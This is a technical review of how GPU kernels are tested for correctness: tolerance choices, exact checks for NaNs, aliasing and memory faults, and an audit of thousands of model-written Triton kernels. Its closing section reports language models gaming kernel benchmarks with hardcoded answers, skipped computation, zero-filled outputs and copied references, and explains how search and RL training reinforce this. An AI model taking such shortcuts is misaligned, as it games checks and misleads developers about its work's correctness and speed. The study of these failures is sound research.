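Many checks set a separate tolerance for each data type. PyTorch's test function, assert_close, uses an rtol of 1.6 × 10⁻² for bf16, 10⁻³ for fp16 and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for fp32, and an atol of 10⁻⁵ for all three. Shi applied these defaults to correct kernels from Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, and 24% of the runs failed.

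Often the error was in the reference. In one case from the backward pass of RMS normalisation, the fp64 result was about 0.00146491 and the Liger kernel returned 0.00146484. The reference, PyTorch in bf16, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, and the test rejected the kernel because its result didn't match the reference.

Developers usually respond to such failures by loosening the tolerance. Shi searched the full histories of 11 kernel libraries for commits that changed test tolerances, and estimated that developers loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One bf16 test in Liger-Kernel has an atol of 10,000.

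A test in vLLM set both tolerances to 0.5 for most of its configurations. It missed a bug in which the kernel used a wrong memory offset and corrupted the outputs for some sequences. The developers who fixed the bug also lowered the tolerance to between 5 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The loose tolerance may not have been the only reason the test missed the bug, since the test also compared just one output head and channel and left out some bf16 cases.

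### Thresholds derived from the computation

A tester can calculate the tolerance from the length of the sum and the number format. Shah and Shrestha use an absolute tolerance of roughly 4 · ε · √N · scale, where ε is the precision of the format, N is the number of terms and scale reflects the size of the values. For a million fp32 terms of total size 1, the tolerance is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ if ε is the unit roundoff.

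They also checked how far such thresholds were from the errors of correct and wrong results. They measured a correct operator's error, then added disturbances of known size until the result counted as wrong. In the test that reorders a sum, the correct operator had an error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the threshold was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, and wrong results began at 2.4 × 10⁻³. In a second test, with inputs designed to expose a bad summation order, the smallest error that counted as wrong was only 1.2 times the threshold of 10⁻³, so they rely on other tests to catch such errors.

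Developers at AMD have proposed a similar rule for their kernel library aiter, to replace a fixed atol of 100 in some tests. As Shi reports it, the rule is

rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K · u_acc)

atol = f · 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ · max(u_c, 2u_o, K · u_acc).

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the computation, the output and the running total, K is the length of the sums, r is the reference output and f is a safety factor. The remaining term is the largest output, rounded down to a power of two.

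The AMD rule adapts to the size of the outputs but can still be far too loose for small ones. For example, in a matrix product with K = 4,096, standard normal inputs, bf16 computation and output, and an fp32 running total, the largest of several million outputs is about 350. The rule's power of two is then 256, and atol is 2f. With f = 1, the test accepts −1 where the correct output is 1, although rounding an output near 1 to bf16 changes it by less than 0.004.

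Shi's own tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error bound for every output element. The tester writes the reference as a series of operations and states the precision of each one, for example that a sum runs in fp32 and its result is stored in bf16. The tester doesn't specify the order of additions, because a correct kernel may add in any order. The tool then runs the reference in fp64 on the actual test inputs and tracks a bound on the rounding error accumulated in each value. This bound grows when terms cancel or when the program divides by a small number. Each kernel output must differ from the fp64 value by no more than the bound for that element.

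Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operators from three libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPU models. On one of them, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. To see whether better fixed tolerances would close the gap, Shi tried 400 combinations on a subset of 53 faults. Combinations that kept false alarms to 1% or less in every group of Liger inputs caught at most 31 of these faults, while numoracle caught 50.

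This accuracy requires someone to specify the precision of every step, and a kernel that rounds in additional places falls outside the specification even if its developer considers it correct. The narrower bounds also assume that rounding errors average out, though the tool has a mode that drops this assumption and uses worst-case bounds. The tool returns no verdict on inputs where it can't rule out an overflow or a division by zero.

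*MKEvolve* suggests splitting a long computation into its operations and giving each one its own tolerance. In its measurements, the largest bf16 error of a correct kernel ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁵ for softmax to 0.5 for a matrix multiplication, so no single tolerance suits a block that contains both. It planted four bugs in an attention block, such as a missing last tile and a running total kept in bf16 instead of fp32, and checked the final output at atol values of 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. No value both accepted every correct bf16 run and caught all four bugs. But testing operations separately requires their intermediate results, which a fully fused kernel never writes to memory.

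### Calibration on correct runs

Testers can also measure the error of a correct kernel and set the tolerance slightly above it. Sarkar argued in *The Correctness Illusion* that benchmark tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than the errors of correct kernels. Sarkar (2026) then calculated tighter tolerances in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, using 8,076 test results for the same 26 kernels. For each operation and data type, he recorded the largest error in each passing run of the correct kernel, took the 95th percentile of these values and multiplied it by 1.5.

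Most of the new tolerances were much smaller than the hand-picked ones:

| Operation | Data type | Hand-picked atol | Calibrated atol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | fp16 | 5 × 10⁻² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,184 |
| Softmax | fp16 | 2 × 10⁻² | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 874 |
| GELU | fp32 | 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 140 |
| Matrix multiplication | fp32 | 5 × 10⁻² | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 55 |
| Layer normalisation | fp32 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 |

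With the calibrated tolerances, the test flagged 2,034 of 2,467 runs of faulty kernels (82.4%), up from 1,805 (73.2%) with the old ones. False alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs of correct kernels. Detection improved most for softmax kernels with padding bugs. For one of them, it rose from 28% to 66% in fp16 but stayed at 61% in fp32. Detection hardly improved for bugs that make the output wrong everywhere, such as GELU's missing factor of 0.5, because the old tolerances already caught them in nearly every run.

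The false-alarm rate could be higher than these figures on new data. Sarkar has not yet tested the tolerances on runs he didn't use for calibration, and all the data come from one GPU model. The calibrated atol for tanh in fp16, for example, is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but rounding a correct output between 0.5 and 1 to fp16 can change it by as much as 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Even a perfect kernel could therefore fail when its outputs in that range are compared with an unrounded reference.

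Shah and Shrestha object that calibration requires a known-correct kernel for every operation, whereas a formula also works for operations the tester has never seen. SOL-ExecBench avoids this requirement by calibrating on repeated runs of the reference. This measures the reference's error, but the resulting tolerance may be too tight for a correct candidate that adds numbers in a different order.

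### Judging both programs against fp64

If the reference can be less accurate than the candidate, it makes sense to compare both with a more precise result. The tester runs the reference once more in fp64 and accepts the candidate if

E_candidate ≤ c · E_reference + t,

where each E is the error relative to the fp64 run, c is a small factor and t is a minimum allowance for cases where the reference happens to be almost exact. PyTorch's tests for its compiler work this way. They compare root-mean-square errors, and c is usually 2 or 3.

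Liger's gradient would pass under this rule, because its error is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ and the reference's is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. The rule also adapts to the length of the sums and the size of the inputs without a formula, because both affect the reference's error. But where the reference is inaccurate, a faulty candidate may be equally inaccurate and still pass.

The textbook matrix multiplication would probably still fail, because its error of about 50 is likely to be far more than three times that of PyTorch, which adds in a better order. The rule requires a candidate to be about as accurate as the reference as well as to compute the same function, so whether this is a false rejection depends on whether the developer wants that accuracy.

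The extra run also takes time and memory. A tensor of 4,096 × 393,216 elements occupies 12.9 gigabytes in fp64, and many GPUs are much slower in fp64 than in fp32.

### Counting representable numbers

Numerical libraries often state errors in units in the last place (ulps). One ulp is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers, so it grows with the magnitude of the result. In fp32 it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ just above 1 and 0.031 just above 262,144. A limit of a few ulps works well for functions of a single number, such as an exponential, whether the outputs are large or small.

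Ulp error, which measures how many floating-point numbers apart two results are, works badly for sums that cancel. If the correct result is 0 and a kernel returns 10⁻³⁰, the difference is harmless in practice, but the ulp error is huge because more than 200 million fp32 numbers lie between the two. Sarkar's validator records the largest and average ulp error of every run, but his calibrated tolerances are absolute.

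### Norms over the whole tensor

A test can divide the size of the whole error by the size of the whole reference output, ‖candidate − reference‖ / ‖reference‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. This avoids both weaknesses of allclose, which tests each element separately. An all-zero softmax has an error of 100% however small the correct outputs are, and a few outputs near zero no longer make a correct matrix multiplication fail.

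It would also have caught two of the faulty softmax kernels that KernelBench accepted. One writes only half of its outputs, which gives an error of about 71% if the other half stay at zero. The other shifts every value by one position, which gives an error of about 39% with uniform inputs.

But a norm can hide large errors in a few elements. If a kernel wrongly sets a fraction q of typical elements to zero, the relative error is √q. A limit of 1% therefore permits one element in 10,000 to be wrongly zeroed, or about 160,000 elements in the large softmax task. A mistake in the last, partly filled block can easily affect fewer. El arar and colleagues make the same point about error analysis, where a bound on the norm can't show which components have large errors. Computing a norm for each row, or adding a loose limit on every element, would reduce this risk.

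### What a tighter tolerance changes

*KernelBench-Verified* tested its kernels at both 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The stricter setting had the largest effect on the 100 single-operation tasks. Speedup here means the average over the tasks a model solved, compared with PyTorch using TF32:

| Model | Correct at 10⁻³ | Correct at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup at 10⁻³ | Speedup at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
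| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

GPT-5.5's kernels appear to be faster than PyTorch at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and slower at 10⁻³, although the model wrote no new kernels. The average rose because the stricter test removed 16 tasks on which its kernels were slow. If the results on the other 83 tasks stayed the same, the 16 had an average speedup of about 0.16, meaning they took about six times as long as PyTorch.

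*KernelBench-Verified* says these tasks involve long reductions, such as layer normalisation, batch normalisation and softmax, where rounding errors approach 10⁻⁴ and model-written kernels tend to be slower than PyTorch's. Softmax is a doubtful example, because that task's outputs are far too small to differ by 10⁻⁴. Large matrix multiplications may account for many of the 16, because Martínez and Sorensen saw correct ones fail at 10⁻⁴, and a model-written kernel for them can easily be several times slower than PyTorch's library.

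Tightening the tolerance also resolves few of the disagreements between KernelBench's check and Shah and Shrestha's own tests. At the original tolerance of 10⁻², KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 machine-written kernels that their tests rejected. With the fp32 tolerance at 10⁻⁴, it still accepted 1,263 of them, a drop of only 15%, mainly because many of these kernels fail on shapes or special values that the standard check never tries.

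### Bugs no larger than rounding errors

Some bugs change the output so little that, on ordinary inputs, no workable tolerance can distinguish them from rounding error. The clearest example is FlagGems' instance-normalisation kernel, in which Vu and Tan found the wrong sign before ε. With a variance of 1 and the default ε, its result is off by 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The output being tested may be off by only a tenth of that, because the kernel uses the variance to update a running average. With PyTorch's default momentum of 0.1, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the new variance. If the average starts at 1, a single call returns 1.000002 instead of 1. Even with its strict fp32 defaults, PyTorch's assert_close permits a difference of 1.13 × 10⁻⁵ there, so the bug passes. After about eight calls on similar data, the error would be large enough to fail the test.

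A tolerance tight enough to catch the bug might also reject correct kernels that add the pixels one after another. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the variance is a sum of 65,536 terms, so √N · u is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as large as the bug's full effect of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Shah and Shrestha's formula would set the tolerance at about 6 × 10⁻⁵, three times the bug's effect, so a tester would have to lower it below 2 × 10⁻⁵ to catch the bug.

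## Checks that need no tolerance

A tester can check some properties exactly, without judging how close two numbers are, so a failure can't be due to a badly chosen threshold. For kernels, the useful ones are that NaNs and infinities appear where the reference has them, that repeated runs return the same bits, that each output has its own memory, that the kernel writes nothing outside that memory, and that leftover data in memory doesn't affect the result.

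### NaNs and infinities

CUDA's fmaxf function returns the larger of two fp32 numbers. If one of them is NaN, it returns the other, because it treats a NaN as missing data, according to NVIDIA's *__nv_fmaxf*. PyTorch's *torch.maximum* describes the opposite rule, under which the NaN is the result. A kernel that uses fmaxf for ReLU, which is the maximum of x and 0, therefore matches PyTorch on every input except NaN:

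| x | PyTorch: maximum(x, 0) | CUDA: fmaxf(x, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +∞ | +∞ | +∞ |
| NaN | NaN | 0 |

The last row matters because NaNs are often the first sign that training has failed. A value overflows to infinity, a later step computes ∞ − ∞ or 0 × ∞, and the resulting NaN spreads until the training loss is NaN too, at which point developers notice and stop the run. But if all the weights before a ReLU have become NaN and the rest of the network depends only on the ReLU's output, a ReLU that uses fmaxf returns only zeros. The later layers still compute a finite loss from those zeros, so training continues even though the network's output no longer depends on its input.

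Shah and Shrestha had such a failure when they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model. A parameter that should have made the model's internal state shrink at each step drifted until the state grew instead, and a NaN appeared near training step 250. Their kernels passed the NaN on, so they saw the problem and corrected the formula.

Programmers can easily pick the wrong maximum. PyTorch offers one that propagates NaNs and another, documented in *torch.fmax*, that ignores them. The standard maximum in CUDA's C++ library also ignores NaNs, according to NVIDIA's *cuda::maximum and cuda::minimum*. Triton's elementwise maximum does the same unless the programmer asks it to propagate them.

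Some kernels that use fmaxf still propagate NaN. For the row (1, NaN, 3), a softmax kernel with fmaxf finds a maximum of 3, but then adds e^(NaN − 3), which is NaN, to the denominator. All three outputs are therefore NaN, as in PyTorch. An infinite input can reveal a mismatch that a NaN input does not. For the row (1, +∞), PyTorch subtracts the maximum and gets ∞ − ∞, which is NaN, so the denominator and both outputs are NaN. A kernel that skips the subtraction computes e/∞ and ∞/∞, and returns (0, NaN).

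To test this, a harness places NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input, runs both programs, and checks that NaN, +∞ and −∞ appear in the same positions in both outputs. PyTorch's allclose makes the same comparison if equal_nan is true. The standard test misses these faults because its inputs are all finite.

An exact comparison can also reject a legitimate shortcut. For example, the reference might multiply x by a weight matrix W and then sum each row of the result, while the rewrite sums each column of W first and multiplies x by those sums. On ordinary inputs the two programs differ only by rounding. But if one input is +∞ and its column of W contains 1 and −0.5, the reference adds +∞ and −∞ and returns NaN, while the rewrite multiplies +∞ by 0.5 and returns +∞. A check that compares only whether each output is finite would accept the shortcut, but it would also accept a kernel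 that returns an infinity with the wrong sign.

### Repeated runs

Wafer's engineers added a repeatability check after the softmax kernel that read past its memory passed allclose. The check runs a kernel several times on the same inputs with the same seed and requires bit-identical outputs. Their harness was already running each kernel repeatedly to check its timing, but it discarded the outputs. The faulty kernel fails the new check because the leftover data it reads change between runs. The engineers also made the harness release PyTorch's cached memory between runs, since the kernel might otherwise read the same leftover data each time and produce identical outputs.

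The same check can expose a data race, in which threads access the same memory in an uncontrolled order and at least one of them writes to it, but it may need many runs. If a race changes the output in one run out of 100, five runs will all agree about 95% of the time, and 100 runs will all agree about 37% of the time. No number of runs will expose a race that never changes the output on the tester's GPU.

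Correct kernels can fail this check too. Many kernels combine partial sums with atomic additions, which ensure that no thread's contribution is lost but don't fix the order of the additions, so the last bits of the result may vary. Veit cites measurements by Shanmugavelu and colleagues in which the results of two PyTorch operations, scatter_reduce and index_add, varied between runs by a few parts in a million on an H100. The output of a reference that uses either operation might therefore also change between runs.

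Such small differences can accumulate. In the same study, 1,000 training runs of a graph neural network produced 1,000 different sets of weights, although the loss curves were indistinguishable. Preventing the variation can slow training. Veit also cites Qiang and colleagues, who found that a deterministic backward pass for the attention kernel FlashAttention-3 reduced throughput by up to 37.9%.

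Veit keeps accuracy and repeatability as separate contracts, so a developer can promise one without the other. A sensible default might be to require bitwise repeatability only where the reference has it.

### Outputs that share memory

A kernel can return the right numbers and then overwrite them on the next call. This happens if it allocates one output buffer and reuses it:

```
y1 = candidate(a)    # correct
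y2 = candidate(b)    # correct, but stored in the same buffer
                     # y1 now holds the result for b
```

This fault is called aliasing. The standard test compares each output before making the next call, so it doesn't detect the change to y1. If a model applies the module to a and then to b and adds the two outputs, it gets twice the output for b. Aliasing can also break training, because PyTorch keeps many intermediate outputs for the backward pass.

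To detect aliasing, a harness can keep the first output and a copy of it, call the candidate on different inputs, and check that the first output still equals its copy. The repeatability check also needs copies, because without them it may compare a buffer with itself and pass even if every run returned something different.

Shah and Shrestha found 25 kernels with this fault in the audit described below. One is a matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04, which they attribute to the reused buffer. That seems doubtful unless the matrices were very small, because reusing the buffer saves only the allocation, and PyTorch already makes allocations fast by keeping freed memory for reuse.

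### Writes past the output and uncleared memory

Two bugs that Vu and Tan found show what a comparison of outputs can miss.

The first is in flash-linear-attention (fla), a library of attention kernels. Its backward kernel for squared ReLU processes 4,096 elements per block. In the last block, it should stop at the end of the tensor, but it writes all 4,096 results. If the output has 64 elements, those 64 match the reference exactly, but the other 4,032 results overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Some other tensor in the program may then contain wrong numbers, with nothing to indicate that this kernel caused them.

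The second bug is in a summation kernel from the library Triton-distributed. Each block adds its partial sum to a single output cell with an atomic addition. The program allocates this cell with torch.empty, which doesn't clear it, so if the cell contains c, the kernel returns c plus the correct sum. A test passes if the cell contains zero, as new GPU memory often does. In a longer program the cell often contains another value, because PyTorch reuses freed memory and may cut a new tensor out of a larger piece of it, as NVIDIA's *Memory Issues* explains. For example, if the first call returns 10, the program discards the result and the second call receives the same cell, then the second call returns 30 when the true sum is 20.

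To provoke this bug, a harness can allocate a tensor of the output's size, fill it with NaNs and free it just before the call. PyTorch will then probably give the same memory to the candidate. A sum that starts from NaN ends as NaN, which any comparison will detect. This might also have exposed the softmax kernel that never wrote half of its outputs. It would not expose a kernel that uses fmaxf to keep a running maximum in an uncleared cell, because fmaxf discards the NaN. A second run with a very large number in place of the NaNs covers that case.

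### What compute-sanitizer looks for

For memory and timing faults in general, NVIDIA provides compute-sanitizer, a program that monitors a kernel while it runs. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer*, the manual, describes four tools:

| Tool | What it reports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| memcheck | reads and writes outside allocated memory, or at misaligned addresses | an overrun that lands in another allocation |
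| initcheck | reads of GPU memory that the program never wrote | by default, anything in shared memory |
| racecheck | conflicting accesses by different threads to shared memory | races in the GPU's main memory |
| synccheck | misused barriers, such as one that only some threads of a block reach | a barrier that the programmer forgot |

Memcheck is the right tool for the fla bug, and initcheck for the Triton-distributed bug. Racecheck covers missing barriers, which can let one thread read shared memory before another has written to it.

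PyTorch's memory management can hide the first two kinds of fault. PyTorch gets large blocks from CUDA and divides them among its tensors, so a write past the end of a tensor can stay inside a valid block, and memcheck then doesn't report it. PyTorch's developers discovered this while looking for a memory corruption bug that NVIDIA's older checker had missed. PyTorch's *Add env variable to bypass CUDACachingAllocator for debugging* describes their solution, a setting that makes PyTorch request memory for each tensor directly from CUDA. PyTorch's *CUDA Environment Variables* (2026) still lists it, as PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING. Initcheck probably needs the same setting, because a reused block contains data from an earlier tensor and so doesn't look uninitialised.

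Even separate allocations can lie next to each other, and memcheck can then miss an out-of-bounds write. NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* demonstrates this with a kernel that scales an array of 512 numbers. The kernel runs 1,024 threads and should use only those with an index below 512, but the programmer wrote "less than or equal to", so thread 512 changes the number just after the array. The program still prints the expected results, but memcheck reports the error. When the program allocates a second array directly after the first, memcheck reports no errors because the address is now valid.

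One remedy is the padding option, which leaves an unusable gap after each allocation. It uses extra memory, and memcheck may still miss an access that jumps over the gap. Since version 13.1, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler can also store the start and end of an array with every pointer to it, so memcheck can detect when an access leaves its own array. NVIDIA reports that this also makes checking faster, in some cases by nearly a factor of ten. But developers have to recompile their code, and the option is part of the CUDA C++ compiler, so it presumably doesn't help with Triton kernels.

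Arrays in shared memory are harder to protect, because the padding option can't separate them. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) discusses this problem for a convolution kernel that a language model had improved over 13 rounds, until it ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. The paper warns that reading past the end of a shared-memory array may neither crash the program nor trigger a report from compute-sanitizer. Code with such a read may work on current GPUs and fail on later ones.

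Hardware from different makers also differs in which errors it reports. Veit cites Wen and colleagues, who ran 87,840 automatically generated variants of PyTorch models on hardware from five makers. About 1,700 out-of-bounds index accesses raised an error on NVIDIA and Intel hardware but passed silently on AMD's.

A clean report from compute-sanitizer is weak evidence of correctness. It found only 18 of the 82 bugs in Vu and Tan's collection and none of the four data races, although other inputs or settings might have revealed more. It also detects only errors that occur during the run. If a tester runs the fla kernel only on tensors whose length is a multiple of 4,096, no bad write occurs, so there is none to report.

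### Twelve gates

In August 2026, Shah and Shrestha combined exact checks with tolerance-based ones in a single verifier and applied it to thousands of kernels written by language models. They call each check a gate and base the set on Veit's classes of contracts. The table shows how many of 2,638 kernels failed each gate, and what share that is of the kernels to which the gate applied:

| Gate | What a kernel must do | Failed | Share |
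|---|---|---|---|
| CMP-01 | return correct values for random and extreme inputs, such as zeros and 10⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
| CMP-02 | compute correct gradients | – | – |
| CMP-03 | work at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| ORD-01 | keep the error of reordered sums within a calculated bound | 351 | 13.7% |
| ORD-02 | return identical bits in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| ORD-03 | handle inputs that expose a bad order of summation | 136 | 5.3% |
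| PRC-01 | work in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| PRC-02 | keep running totals in fp32 when inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| EXC-01 | return NaNs and infinities where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| EXC-02 | treat subnormal numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| RES-01 | return the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| RES-02 | stay within the GPU's limits on registers and memory | – | – |

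Subnormal numbers are those below a format's smallest normal value, and many fast kernels replace them with zero. CMP-02 and RES-02 didn't apply, because these kernels have no backward pass and came without hardware-usage data. The verifier also checks for aliasing, which it counts separately from ORD-02.

Before using the verifier on other people's code, Shah and Shrestha wrote 19 deliberately broken kernels, such as one that returns its input and one that caches an old answer. The verifier had to reject all 19 and accept the correct reference. They also set rules that favour the kernels under test. For example, if the reference can't run on an input, the verifier doesn't count a kernel's failure on that input.

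### The audit of 2,638 kernels

The kernels come from the training data for Dr. Kernel, a project that trains language models to write Triton code. Its public collection contains 8,920 examples, each ending with a Triton kernel that replaces a PyTorch module. Shah and Shrestha selected from them in four steps:

1. They kept 3,134 kernels whose reference contains a matrix multiplication, convolution, attention, softmax, scan, normalisation or reduction. This left out purely elementwise operations.
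2. Of these, 2,970 had a recorded speedup, which they took to mean that the original project had accepted the kernel as correct.
3. They removed 51 that took no floating-point tensor as input, since most gates work by changing such inputs.
4. They removed another 281 that failed for reasons they attributed to their own software, such as compilation errors, leaving 2,638.

Of the remaining kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one gate, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed an exact check, which Shah and Shrestha think no choice of tolerance could excuse. Among the exact failures, 868 kernels lost a NaN or infinity, 126 gave output that varied between runs, 25 had aliasing, 16 caused a CUDA error during testing and 62 didn't run at all. Some kernels had more than one of these faults. Shah and Shrestha left subnormal numbers out of the 39.5% because replacing them with zero is often deliberate. Including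 them would raise the figure to 43.7%.

They also ran their copy of KernelBench's original test on the same kernels:

| | Passed every applicable gate | Failed at least one gate |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench's test accepts | 985 | 1,487 |
| KernelBench's test rejects | 14 | 152 |

Of the kernels that KernelBench's test accepted, 1,487 (60%) failed a gate, and 958 of those failed an exact check. A second run gave nearly the same result, with 1,482 kernels instead of 1,487 and 15 instead of 14.

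If one test accepts only kernels that another also accepts, all their disagreements lie on one side. Shah and Shrestha get this backwards when they argue that a merely stricter test would disagree with KernelBench's in both directions, and that the lopsided result must therefore reflect a blind spot. The table shows that the gates catch nearly everything KernelBench's test catches and reject far more, but it can't show whether the extra rejections are justified.

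### The four defences

Shah and Shrestha offer four defences against the charge that their verifier is simply too strict.

The first is a control. They ran seven of their own kernels through the verifier, and all seven passed every gate that applied. But they had used six of these kernels to set the thresholds, so only the seventh tested the thresholds independently. The shape gate applied to just one of the seven. Well-tested kernels by other developers would have been a better control, since people who write both the rules and the kernels will tend to make the same assumptions about NaNs and repeatability in both.

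The second is their calibration of the thresholds against errors of known size, which supports the gates that use a tolerance but not the exact ones.

The third is the 98.5% agreement between their copy of KernelBench's test and KernelBench's own code, with the few disagreements split almost evenly between the two. This makes the top row of the table credible, because those kernels would pass the standard test, but it doesn't show whether the gates should reject them.

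Shah and Shrestha manually reviewed 31 kernels that KernelBench's test had accepted and their verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken, 8 to be wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and 7 to be outside the scope of the audit. One of the 16, which normalises its input by the root mean square, returns NaN when the input is 10⁶. That number is finite, but random draws from a standard normal distribution never reach it.

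They judged about half of the disputed kernels in the sample to be clearly broken. That share doesn't carry over to all 1,487, because they chose the sample to cover every type of failure, including rare ones. They also drew it before applying the last filters, which removed only one of the 31, so the total may still include some kernels like the other out-of-scope ones.

### How much the 39.5% depends on NaNs

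Without the gate for NaNs and infinities, the share of kernels that fail an exact check falls from 39.5% to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. The counts for the other four kinds of failure add up to 229, so no kernel has two of them. The largest group is the 126 kernels whose output varies between runs, and some of these may simply use atomic additions. Excluding all 126 as well leaves 103 kernels, or 3.9%. Of those, 62 failed to run, and Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that their software may have caused some of these failures. The other 41 (1.6%) have either aliasing or a CUDA error.

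The meaning of the 39.5% therefore depends on whether losing a NaN is a fault. Shah and Shrestha argue that it is, even if nobody intended these kernels to handle NaNs. As with shapes, they reason that a drop-in replacement inherits the behaviour of its PyTorch module, including its treatment of NaNs. A kernel that returns an ordinary number where the module returns NaN has changed that behaviour, even if the change is arguably an improvement.

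This reply is convincing for training kernels, where a lost NaN can hide a failed run. It is weaker for a server that runs a finished model on inputs known to be finite, though an overflow inside the model can still produce a NaN. It is also weaker where PyTorch guarantees no particular behavior, as with infinities in its linear-algebra functions. An exact check removes the need to choose a tolerance, but developers still have to agree on which inputs a kernel must handle.

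The 62.1% figure depends less on NaNs, since 1,132 kernels (42.9%) still fail at least one other gate when the NaN gate is removed. Most of the other gates compare values within a threshold or test shapes and data types that a developer may never have promised to support, so the 42.9% figure is open to the objections that exact checks were meant to avoid.

A recorded speedup is also weak evidence that the original project had accepted a kernel as correct, because the collection doesn't record correctness separately. But the count of 1,487 relies on KernelBench's test, which Shah and Shrestha ran themselves, rather than on the recorded speedups.

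The results don't depend on one type of operation or one version of the software. Leaving out any one of the seven types of operation gives a figure between 31.6% and 41.9%, compared with 39.5% for all seven. On an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of a sample of 245 kernels failed at least one gate.

### A weaker result for CUDA kernels

Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 CUDA kernels from the archive of Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer. This archive does record whether each kernel passed its original test, and all 213 had. They all failed the verifier, mainly because they support only fp32. Since that limit was deliberate, Shah and Shrestha set aside precision-related failures, and 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed.

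Of these 43 kernels, 37 failed at a new shape. Nine treated subnormal numbers differently from the reference, four varied between runs and one returned wrong values. Some kernels failed in more than one way. Six kernels, or 2.8% of the 213, passed the shape gate but had another fault. Anyone who accepts kernels built for a single shape will find few faults in this group.

None of the 43 is classified as losing a NaN or infinity, the most common fault in the Triton collection. This is surprising, because CUDA's fmaxf discards NaNs just as Triton's default maximum does. The choice of kernels may explain it. Shah and Shrestha took the first 214 suitable entries in the archive's set of single operations rather than a random sample, and one timed out. KernelBench's list of single operations begins with matrix multiplications, so if the archive follows the same order, most of the remaining 213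 kernels may never compute a maximum.

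## Code fitted to the test

Unlike ordinary programming mistakes, a language model's mistakes can be shaped by the test meant to catch them. Developers often generate many candidates and keep the fastest one that passes, or train the model to write more code like it. Leaving out part of a computation is an easy way to make it faster, so a kernel that skips work the test doesn't check has an advantage over kernels that do the full computation.

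### Keeping the fastest candidate

Suppose 1% of the candidate kernels a model generates contain a shortcut that passes the test and makes them faster than any complete kernel. A developer who picks one passing candidate at random will rarely get a shortcut, but one who generates 40 and keeps the fastest will get one with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With 300 candidates, the probability is about 95%.

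Searches that build on earlier attempts make this worse. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave agents 40 attempts at each of 59 KernelBench problems and had a language model review the code afterwards. Once an attempt contained a shortcut, later attempts tended to reuse it. Some kernels returned a stored answer, some left out a step such as adding a bias, and some computed only the first part of the output and filled the rest with zeros.

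Stored answers were rare except with GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models. The reviewer flagged between 104 and 139 of its attempts for each version of the agent. With one version, GPT-5.2's kernels appeared to run 5.34 times as fast as PyTorch on average, but this fell to 2.85 times after Hari and colleagues removed the flagged code.

### What training reinforces

Training on test results can teach a model to take shortcuts. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, to train a model to write CUDA kernels. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch. A complete ReLU kernel as fast as PyTorch would score 1.3. A kernel that returned its input unchanged and appeared to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch, like one described below, would score 374.3 if it passed.

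In early experiments with a small model, Baronio and colleagues often saw it copy the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Their training method, GRPO, explains why such copies spread. It samples several responses to a task, here 16, and converts each score r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

which determines how strongly training reinforces the response. Suppose 15 responses fail and one copy passes with score r. The mean is r/16 and the standard deviation is r·√15/16, so the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small r is. If eight of the 16 had passed with equal scores, each would have had an advantage of only 1.

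A copy of the reference computes the same function, so it should pass an equivalence test, even though it gives the developer no new kernel. Published counts of "reward hacking" (raising a score without doing the intended task) often combine such copies with code that computes a different function.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a larger model, QwQ-32B, which could write enough working kernels that copying the reference no longer had an advantage. The model still tended to rewrite only easy operations such as ReLU and leave the convolutions to PyTorch, so they gave a score of 0 to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

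*StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to adjust each kernel's score. The model grades the kernel from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including cheating and how many of the operations the kernel covers. These grades determine a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that multiplies the score, and a separate flag for serious cheating sets the score to 0. The score can't exceed 5, which limits how much an implausible speedup can raise it. CUDA experts then checked up to 15 attempts at each of 50 tasks for copied PyTorch code and hardcoded outputs, both of which the prompt had prohibited.

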